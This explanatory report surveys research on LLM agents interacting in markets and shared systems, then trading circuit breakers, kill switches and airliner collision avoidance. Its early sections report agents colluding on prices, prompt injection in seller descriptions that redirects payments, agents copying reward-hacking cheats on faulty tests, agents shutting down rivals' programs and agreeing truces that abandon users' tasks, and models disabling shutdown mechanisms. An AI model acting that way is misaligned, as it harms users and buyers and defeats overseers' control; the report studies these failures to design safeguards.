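LLM sellers that could message each other did not reliably raise prices in an experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three sellers, each with a cost of 10 per unit, set prices for ten rounds and could send the others a short message each round. The seller with the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking, and three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. Five runs are too few to rank the instructions. Communication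 may matter more with more capable models or more time, since Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models used other channels to collude.

#### What happens when the sellers differ

All these sellers were much more alike than real competitors are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started from a standard argument about why differences should matter. Take the two shops from the earlier pricing example, which each earn $32 a day if both charge the competitive price of $4, and $36 if both charge $6. A shop that drops to $4 while the other stays at $6 earns $40 that day. If the other shop responds by charging $4 for good, both earn $32 from then on. Let δ be the weight a shop gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the high price is worthwhile only if

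36 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 40 + 32δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, and both shops have to meet the condition. If one of them cares little about future profits, it will cut its price, and the other can't keep prices high alone. A shop that can't see its competitor's prices has a similar problem, because it doesn't know when to retaliate.

Keppo and colleagues then tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. Two patient agents settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one agent's instructions set a short horizon, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21 per cent), because the smaller one followed the larger one. The figure rose to 36 per cent with three patient agents, but was only 3 per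 cent with five agents.

The effect of impatience depends on how the instructions express it. When Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit was always better than later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The instructions still asked for profits "over many periods", which may have led the agents to keep taking future profits into account.

How a firm uses a model may matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market in which two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every sale. In such a market, most older learning programs push prices down almost to cost. LLM agents kept prices high when they read the full recent history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period. When both agents instead read only a summary and chose a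 mix of prices for the next 25 periods, prices fell towards cost.

Prices could stay above cost even when the agents had different set-ups. One agent would set a very high price, and the other learned to stay just below it and take the sales. Occasionally, the first agent briefly cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Differences between agents therefore don't always protect buyers, and a regulator who knew only the model and its instructions could not predict the price.

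Consulting an LLM costs more than running one step of an older algorithm, which is one reason to do it only every 25 periods. The cost may be worthwhile against a competitor that learns slowly. Programs that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle, and the LLM agents made money by undercutting them in the meantime. The LLM agents lost most of this advantage against programs that used their competitor's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

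### Agents that buy, sell and form alliances

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer and each business had its own LLM agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about menus and prices, received offers and paid. A purchase succeeded only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

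When the customers' agents received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest total benefit possible. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

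The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors it was only 4.5 times. If the offers are equally good, taking the first one does the customer no harm, but harm would come later from how businesses adapt. A restaurant that loses most of its orders because it replies slowly gains more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices, and its competitors have the same incentive.

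#### Text that works as a command

An LLM agent reads both its user's instructions and a seller's description as text, and may fail to keep them apart. A dishonest seller can therefore hide commands for the customer's agent in the description, a technique called prompt injection. This wouldn't work on a pricing program that reads only numbers. Bansal and colleagues tested prompt injection along with invented awards, fake reviews and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injected commands often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the results are reported model by model, so the figures don't describe current agents from different developers. But they suggest that one company's dishonest agent can sometimes easily manipulate another company's honest one.

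#### Three agents and one processor

Huang and colleagues also had three agents, A, B and C, share one graphics processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Only the first 20 hours were cheap, and no agent could afford to finish at the later price. An agent that had just completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A used this to move C ahead of B. C often returned the favour, and in some runs A wrote in its reasoning about making an ally. When the favour cost nothing, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, leaving B unable to finish its job.

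The researchers class this as a harmful monopoly, but the alliance completed two jobs, the most that 20 hours allowed, at B's expense. If the agents had taken turns, all three would have finished the first stage after 18 hours, with too little time left for any of them to complete the second. An alliance like this is unfair, but preventing it would not necessarily help the group.

### Cheating that spreads

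Agents that work together can also copy each other's bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test no honest solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

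Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When agents without teammates were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

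Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Perhaps the record showed them a method that worked, even when the reviewer had rejected it. A warning from an honest teammate was more useful if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 per cent if it had.

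Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid scripted one agent in each network to cheat and 64 to work honestly. Among the rest, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent within three rounds. When they did post warnings, the share was 12 per cent at the end.

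At most six of the 191 unscripted agents in a network (about 3 per cent) could see the planted cheat at first, so most of the initial 11 per cent must have cheated for another reason. In a further experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, which suggests that seeing others fail is one such reason. On the second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 attempts. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may therefore partly reflect differences between problems and rounds. The tests with small teams are better evidence of copying, because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat.

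### Quarrels and truces

In its own tests, Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that rivals were deliberately sabotaging their work and started to fight, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). They shut down each other's running programs. Each test used three copies of one model, and Anthropic got the idea from behaviour it had seen in real use, according to an extract on a link-sharing site (skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*).

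The two Wikipedia bots that kept changing each other's links could only repeat the same edit. LLM agents can make such a conflict much worse by searching for new ways to win, but they can also end it. *When AI Agents Clash* describes how some of Anthropic's agents found out that the others were merely following different instructions, apologised, removed the harmful software they had installed and asked for human help. Mythos 5 settled 98 per cent of its conflicts by truce. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most likely to use force and repeatedly locked their rivals out.

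A truce between agents may not be good for their users. Some agents agreed to hold a contest in which the losers would abandon the tasks people had given them. If the agents had belonged to three companies, two customers would have lost their work under a deal they knew nothing about. Asking the three people what they wanted would have been slower but fairer.

A language model also usually needs a second or more to write a reply, so LLM agents are too slow to take part directly in a loop like the one among high-frequency traders in 2010, let alone negotiate a way out. They could still make such a loop more likely by choosing the settings of faster programs. In a loop with one round a day, like the one between the two booksellers, an agent would have enough time to notice that the price made no sense. But it might not notice, since nothing in the pricing experiments suggests that agents treat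 high prices as a problem.

### The same model making the same mistake

Agents can also collectively do harm without responding to each other. Suppose 100 trading firms each use an agent that wrongly treats 2 per cent of news reports as a reason to sell. If the errors are independent, about two firms sell by mistake after a typical report, and ten or more do so less than once in 20,000 reports. If all the firms use the same model and their agents make identical errors, all 100 sell by mistake after one report in 50. The average number of mistaken sales is the same in both cases, and so is each agent's error rate, so a firm that checks only its own agent's error rate would notice no difference.

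Real models lie between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. Buying from another developer may therefore provide less protection as models improve. However, the study tested models on questions rather than trades, and firms' own data and instructions could make their agents' decisions less alike.

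Shopping agents show a similar overlap. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) describes research by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73 per cent of the time. That figure depends on how many agents took part. With four others, it would be 73 per cent even if each agreed independently only 28 per cent of the time. Some agreement is desirable, because a good product should attract several recommendations. The overlap would do harm if it sent thousands of customers to a seller that had merely learned what the models respond to.

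Financial authorities worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, which would make a shock worse. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund raised a related concern about herding in 2026. Neither warning describes a crash that language models have caused.

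### Different models misreading each other

Using a variety of models would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but it could cause misunderstandings. If one scheduling agent writes that Tuesday would suit its user, another developer's agent might treat this suggestion as a firm booking. The driving models with different national conventions often failed to let an ambulance through for a similar reason.

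Whether misunderstanding between agents does harm depends on whether other people want them to cooperate. It would have harmed the people in the ambulance, but it benefited customers when Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM agent with a Q-learning program. The two never settled into stable collusion within 1,000 periods because, the researchers explain, the Q-learning program could not interpret the pricing patterns the LLM agent used to try to establish cooperation. Prices ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above it if learning continued, compared with 22 per cent for two LLM agents.

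An LLM and a Q-learning program differ far more than two LLMs do, so this result may not carry over to agents from different developers, such as OpenAI and Google. Their models were trained on much of the same text and can exchange messages to clarify meaning. Hardly any of the experiments described here have language models from different developers interact live. They mostly vary the instructions, the size of the model or how a firm uses it.

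Vaid comes closest, having given other models a team record containing an accepted cheat, apparently written by an agent running on an OpenAI model. Cheating increased for every OpenAI model tested and for two small open models from other developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a mixed team, an agent that reports faults like this could stop a cheat from spreading, and its warnings might reach the others in time. But the ranking of developers may not last. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

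## Circuit breakers, limits and kill switches

The simplest response to an interaction failure is to stop the systems involved, which can work even when nobody knows the cause. A circuit breaker does this automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Its designers also have to decide what action it takes (such as a halt or a limit), how activity restarts, and which operator has the power to impose these rules on everyone involved.

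On 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The computer checked how far the price would move if stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a given level, set one another off in a chain. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, it paused trading if the move would exceed six index points in either direction, a little over half a per cent at that afternoon's prices. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The computer then restarted the market with the same kind of auction that opened each trading day, in which buy and sell orders meet at a single price. The exchange could impose the pause on every trader because all E-mini trading went through it.

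CME Group credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing offers. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators agreed the pause had worked well, but thought five seconds might be too short after major news. Five seconds is plenty of time for a program that has stopped trading because prices are moving too fast to trust, but barely enough for a person to read a headline. One success doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, which also followed the labelling of late trades.

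The pause covered only futures, so it did not stop individual shares from collapsing. CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in the stock markets too.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010, American regulators introduced a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price had moved sharply within the previous five minutes. The pause came only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* gives this as a reason for replacing the pauses with price bands, which block extreme trades before they happen. The exchanges began using the bands in 2013.

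A share can trade only within a fixed percentage of its reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares above $3, the percentage is normally 5, according to the official site of the LULD ("limit up, limit down") Plan. If the reference price is $40, the share can trade only between $38 and $42. A market maker can still post an offer to buy at one cent, but nobody can sell to it. If heavy selling brings the lowest offer to sell down to $38, and the offers at that price aren't all taken or cancelled within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading on every exchange for at least five minutes.

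Because the reference price follows the market, the bands catch sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that falls 1 per cent a minute stays about 3 per cent below its reference price and never reaches the limit, even though it loses 45 per cent of its value in an hour.

Market-wide halts cover part of this gap, because they depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. All share trading stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 per cent, for another 15 minutes after a fall of 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20 per cent. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20 per cent threshold applies. Until 2013 the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, and the 2010 crash did not reach it.

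### August 2015

The first broad test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after falls abroad. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), found that 1,061 of them were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that investors can buy and sell like a company's shares. Trading in each of 79 securities stopped at least five times.

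Traders usually price a fund of American shares from the current prices of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had stopped trading or not yet opened, so traders couldn't be sure what the funds were worth, and some withdrew. With fewer offers left, ordinary orders moved a fund's price further and set off more halts, so the halts had become part of a feedback loop. But the halts can't explain everything, because in QQQ, a large fund of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was nearly 80 per cent below its July level even though all the shares it held had opened on time.

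Other safeguards kept buyers away, according to the market makers who spoke to the exchange. Some had reached their own firms' risk limits and needed a person to override them. Wilson and colleagues think some trading programs probably wrongly flagged the extreme prices as faulty data and switched off. Market makers also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades as errors. For example, a market maker might buy 100 shares at $96.00 and resell them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange then cancels the purchase but not the sale, and the price has risen to $103, the market maker has to replace the shares and loses $690. The exchanges cancelled very few trades in the end, but market makers could not have known that at the time.

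More than 60 per cent of the halts stopped a price that was rising. At the time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. A large fund's price could therefore fall 10 per cent, from $40 to $36, without a halt, but after 9:45 a.m. it could rise only 5 per cent, to $37.80, before it hit the limit. Of the halts on rising prices, 88 per cent came after the bands had narrowed.

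The market-wide halt was not triggered, although SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell by 7.8 per cent. The index showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent, according to a research note by SEC staff summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. It used the previous Friday's closing prices for the many companies whose shares had not yet opened on the NYSE. For example, if 40 per cent of an index by value is still at Friday's prices and the rest has fallen by 8 per cent, the index shows a fall of 4.8 per cent.

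The exchanges responded mainly by changing how trading opens and restarts. In July 2016 they adopted a better reference price for shares that open without a trade, and the NYSE estimates that this cut unnecessary halts by about 75 per cent. In January 2017 the SEC approved a new restart rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017). Previously, other exchanges could resume trading ten minutes after a halt began, even if the listing exchange had not yet found a price. Now they must wait for that price, and nobody may trade until new bands are in place. If the listing exchange has a technical failure, trading can restart elsewhere, with bands of triple width for the first 30 seconds.

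### March 2020

Between 1988 and the start of 2020, the market-wide trading halt took effect only once, in October 1997. The pandemic then caused four halts in ten days. On 16 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell past the 7 per cent threshold for a halt one second after the market opened. After each of the four halts, every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled restart.

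The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group's members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March it closed down 12 per cent. A halt can't undo bad news, so these further falls don't mean the halts failed, but the halts may not have been needed. Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold and thought it would probably have been fine without them, as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

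The halts also reached some linked markets late. Automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, but CME didn't subscribe to the data feeds that carried the messages. Its staff joined a conference call with the stock exchanges and stopped the index futures by hand, about a minute after each halt began. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. While preparing for a rehearsal in 2019, the exchanges had also discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day halt.

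### China's four-day scheme and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5 per cent move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended it for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on the first trading day, 4 January, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January the two halts came at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about a minute between them.

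By then, Shanghai shares had lost 12 per cent since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that a spokesman for the Chinese regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good.

Many observers blamed what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt, making it more likely. In a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who need to sell normally spread their orders over time, but bring them forward if they fear that a halt will trap them. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell $100 million of shares now and another $100 million in an hour. If they all expect a halt, they may sell $2 billion immediately instead of $1 billion, even though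 none wants to sell more in total.

The Chinese thresholds gave traders a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt, because a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next morning. In the United States, the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further fall increased. Traders also demanded more liquidity, while the supply stayed about the same. The researchers found no such link with jumps in a period before the scheme when the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt. This strengthens their case, but the scheme operated for only four days and stopped trading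 on two of them.

Chen and three co-authors used a much longer record, E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose faster and faster as the market neared a threshold, and trading volume also increased, as their model of the magnet effect predicts. But markets tend to become more volatile during any large fall, and nobody can observe the same fall without the circuit breaker.

A study of the American price bands compared falls that reached a limit with other large price moves. Liquidity deteriorated before a share hit its limit, but about as much as it did in the other moves, according to a document on the SEC's website. The document says that liquidity might have deteriorated even without the bands, or that traders might have anticipated the limit.

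Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) counts more directly against the magnet effect, finding that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. The federation represents the businesses that run such halts, but that alone is no reason to doubt the data. Holding back can also do harm if buyers do it. In August 2015, some market makers were reluctant to buy because they feared a market-wide halt would leave them holding the shares for an unexpectedly long time.

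The magnet effect is therefore plausible but far from universal. It is probably strongest when a halt would be long and the threshold is close to the fall on an ordinary bad day. Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's. He also recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

### Limits inside each firm

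A firm can also limit its own programs without its competitors' agreement. Pre-trade checks reject orders that are too large, too far from the market price or beyond the firm's credit limit. Price floors and ceilings similarly constrain pricing software such as the two booksellers' programs. A kill switch is cruder, since it cancels all of a program's open orders and blocks new ones.

Knight Capital had no effective limit of this kind on 1 August 2012. The company used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, staff had installed a new version on seven of eight servers. Some customers' orders carried a marker meant for the new version, but on the eighth server it activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a later change had disconnected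 it from the running total, so it kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff who suspected the new version of the software removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then began to make the same mistake.

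*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) mentions Knight alongside the 2010 crash as a reason to worry about orderly trading, but Knight's error could hardly have triggered a market-wide halt. Knight bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 shares and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in 74 others, so its trades pushed prices in opposite directions and had little net effect on an index. Sharp price moves triggered the single-share pauses then in force, but most of the 154 prices did not move far enough.

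Knight's own position would have been a much better thing to measure. It grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. An enforced limit might have stopped the error within seconds, before anyone understood it.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Since 2018, European Union rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. But risk limits set under the American rule kept some market makers from buying in August 2015, much as firms' own trading pauses had removed buyers in 2010.

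### What could trigger a halt among LLM agents

Markets have an obvious quantity to measure, because every trade has a price. LLM agents do many different things, and any single measurement would catch some failures and miss others.

| Quantity | What it could reveal | Harmless activity that looks similar | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | An agent that keeps buying, or a price spiral | A large purchase the user wants | The user's bank or payment network |
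| Message rate | Agents caught in a rapid exchange | A busy negotiation | The platform that carries the messages |
| Repeated exchanges | Agents that keep making the same request or offer | Routine status checks | The company running either agent |
| Reversals | Agents that undo each other's work | Scheduled maintenance | The site or computer system where they work |

The Wikipedia bots Mathbot and FrescoBot reversed each other only 41 times in two and a half years, so no speed limit would have stopped them. A rule triggered by the third reversal of the same change would have caught the conflict within months. But a simple limit on the number of reversals would also have stopped Addbot, which undid more than 146,000 contributions for a good reason. None of the four quantities would reveal the high prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, because those agents exchanged no messages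 and changed prices at a normal pace.

The threshold also matters because someone has to check the false alarms. Suppose a platform handles a million agent tasks a day and wrongly halts one in a thousand. If each halted task takes a person five minutes to check, that adds up to about 83 hours of work a day. If the staff fall behind, agents that have done nothing wrong will wait in a queue, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

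Developers and payment companies already use some simple limits. In 2025, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stopped an agent by default after ten calls to the language model. Visa announced in April 2025 that people who let agents shop for them would be able to set spending limits. That September, the payment company Stripe introduced a payment credential for agents that works with only one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The same month, Google published a payment protocol that lets a user sign instructions in advance, including a maximum price, for purchases the agent makes on its own.

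These limits are weak because each applies to one agent or one purchase. If thousands of assistants reserve tables at every restaurant in town, none of them breaks a spending limit, because reservations are usually free. The restaurants could respond by requiring deposits or limiting reservations per customer.

A shared limit could create a magnet effect. If ten agents draw on one budget and all stop when it runs out, an agent that waits may find nothing left, so each has a reason to spend early. Separate budgets would remove that incentive but would leave some money unused.

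### Who could halt them

CME could see every E-mini order, but no organisation sees everything that LLM agents do. A payment network can decline a purchase but doesn't see the negotiation behind it. A shopping site can block an agent, but the agent may then continue elsewhere. A model provider can see the text its own model reads and writes, and can cut off a customer, but it has no access to the other side's model. If someone runs an openly available model on their own computers, no provider can cut it off.

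The lack of a central operator matters less for a feedback loop between two agents, because the loop ends if either agent stops responding to the other. One company can therefore end the loop alone, provided it notices the problem. It can't do this when many agents are competing for the same tables, because others will take the place of any agent that stops.

Providers do cut off customers, though not always quickly. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a cyber-espionage campaign whose operators used its model as an agent. The company banned accounts over about ten days as it worked out the extent of the campaign. That is a long time for agents that can send a message every few seconds, although the operators were misusing the model deliberately and tried to conceal it, and an accidental loop might be much easier to recognise.

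A halt also has to work when the agent tries to keep running. In *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), the research group Palisade reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even when told not to interfere with it. Those models are now more than a year old, but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to put the switch on a computer or account that the agent can't change. Agents shouldn't control each other's switches either, given how Anthropic's agents treated their rivals' programs.

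### The harm a halt can do mid-task

Trading halts are relatively safe because an exchange can stop between two trades. An agent's task may have no safe point to stop. If a limit stops an agent that is arranging a trip just after it has paid for a non-refundable flight, the user has a flight but no hotel, which may be worse than having both or neither. An agent stopped partway through moving a company's customer records could leave half in the old system and half in the new one. Similarly, a driverless car that stops where it is can block an ambulance.

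Database designers avoid half-finished work by grouping steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole. An agent booking a flight and a hotel can't rely on this, because no single database covers both companies. It can instead prepare a way to undo each step before it takes the next, for example by choosing a booking it can cancel. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed wider use of such reversals in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), drawing on the way banks can reverse some payments. Reversals need the other party's cooperation, and some actions, such as sending a confidential file, are impossible to undo.

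The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to bring them to a halt in a safe state. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends limits on the tools and data an agent can use, and human approval before irreversible actions. Asking for approval in advance avoids problems such as a half-booked trip, but it takes time, and people who get many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

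How much an agent should finish before it stops depends on what has gone wrong. Two agents in a harmless loop can complete their current step first. An agent that is attacking another company's computers should stop at once, even if that leaves work half-finished, because each further step may add to the damage. The operator often has to choose before knowing what has gone wrong.

The auction after a trading halt gives everyone a new price to respond to, but an LLM agent that restarts with the same instructions and notes may resume the same conflict. Before two agents restart, someone needs to change what at least one of them knows or is allowed to do. The truces in Anthropic's tests suggest that a short message explaining the conflict might sometimes be enough.

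Halting a whole model would be the hardest stop to manage. If a provider switched off a widely used model because some agents were misusing it, agents at thousands of unrelated companies would stop at once, many of them halfway through a task. Some of those companies could switch to another provider's model, but the new model would have to take over bookings, payments and file transfers that the old one had started.

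## Shared rules for aircraft, networks and cars

Systems that follow a common rule about who gives way can avoid a clash without anyone having to stop them. The strongest example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Four American companies make TCAS and at least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

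### How two airliners avoid each other

Two airliners flying straight at each other at 36,000 feet can get a nautical mile closer every four seconds. Each aircraft's TCAS computer queries the other's transponder, a radio that ground radar also relies on, and the transponder replies with its aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply, then divides it by the closing speed to find how much time is left before the aircraft meet.

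At 48 seconds, or 12 miles, both crews hear "Traffic, traffic". They look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, TCAS works out an instruction called a resolution advisory. It projects both a climb and a descent and picks the one that leaves the larger vertical gap, avoiding a path through the other aircraft's altitude where it can. It then sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same choice, such as "do not pass above".

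Before choosing a direction, each computer checks whether it has already received such a message, and if it has, it picks the opposite direction. One aircraft usually detects the threat slightly earlier, so the two rarely choose at the same moment. If they do and both choose to climb, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique 24-bit number, reverses its advisory. The other aircraft is not allowed to reverse to resolve the clash, so they can't both switch and clash again. EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a misleading word for this, because each computer sends its choice to the other without negotiating.

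The pilots should respond within five seconds by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews kept this up until the aircraft passed each other, each aircraft would have moved about 700 feet, and the vertical gap would be about 1,400 feet.

TCAS also works when the other aircraft doesn't have it, as long as that aircraft's transponder reports its altitude. Even when both aircraft have TCAS, one manoeuvre is often enough. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Of the 1,084 encounters with an advisory, only 172 involved advisories to both aircraft.

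The FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites safety studies which estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90% but cause a few new ones. The studies assumed that pilots would respond as the designers expected.

It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from the exchange of messages, because the four makers also use the same decision logic. That is much more than rival carmakers or AI companies are likely to share. A newer system, ACAS Xa, is a better test of whether a small common rule is enough, because it replaces the hand-written logic with a table of best actions that its designers computed from a statistical model of air traffic. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, describes it as fully interoperable with TCAS. But in April 2025 it was still unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe,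 so the two systems had not yet been tested together in everyday traffic there.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed almost at right angles. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, along with a late arrival that he had to guide from another screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his telephone. A German controller who saw the danger tried to call him three times.

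The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
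| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent while the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The two computers worked as intended, giving the crews opposite advice. The Boeing's pilots followed the advice they received. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system was indicating a climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

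Each crew did what its airline had trained it to do. The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions as the most important tool for avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual told pilots to follow an advisory immediately. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere told pilots to follow it even against a controller's instruction. The shared rule settled which aircraft should climb, but the industry had not agreed what pilots should do when a controller contradicted the advisory.

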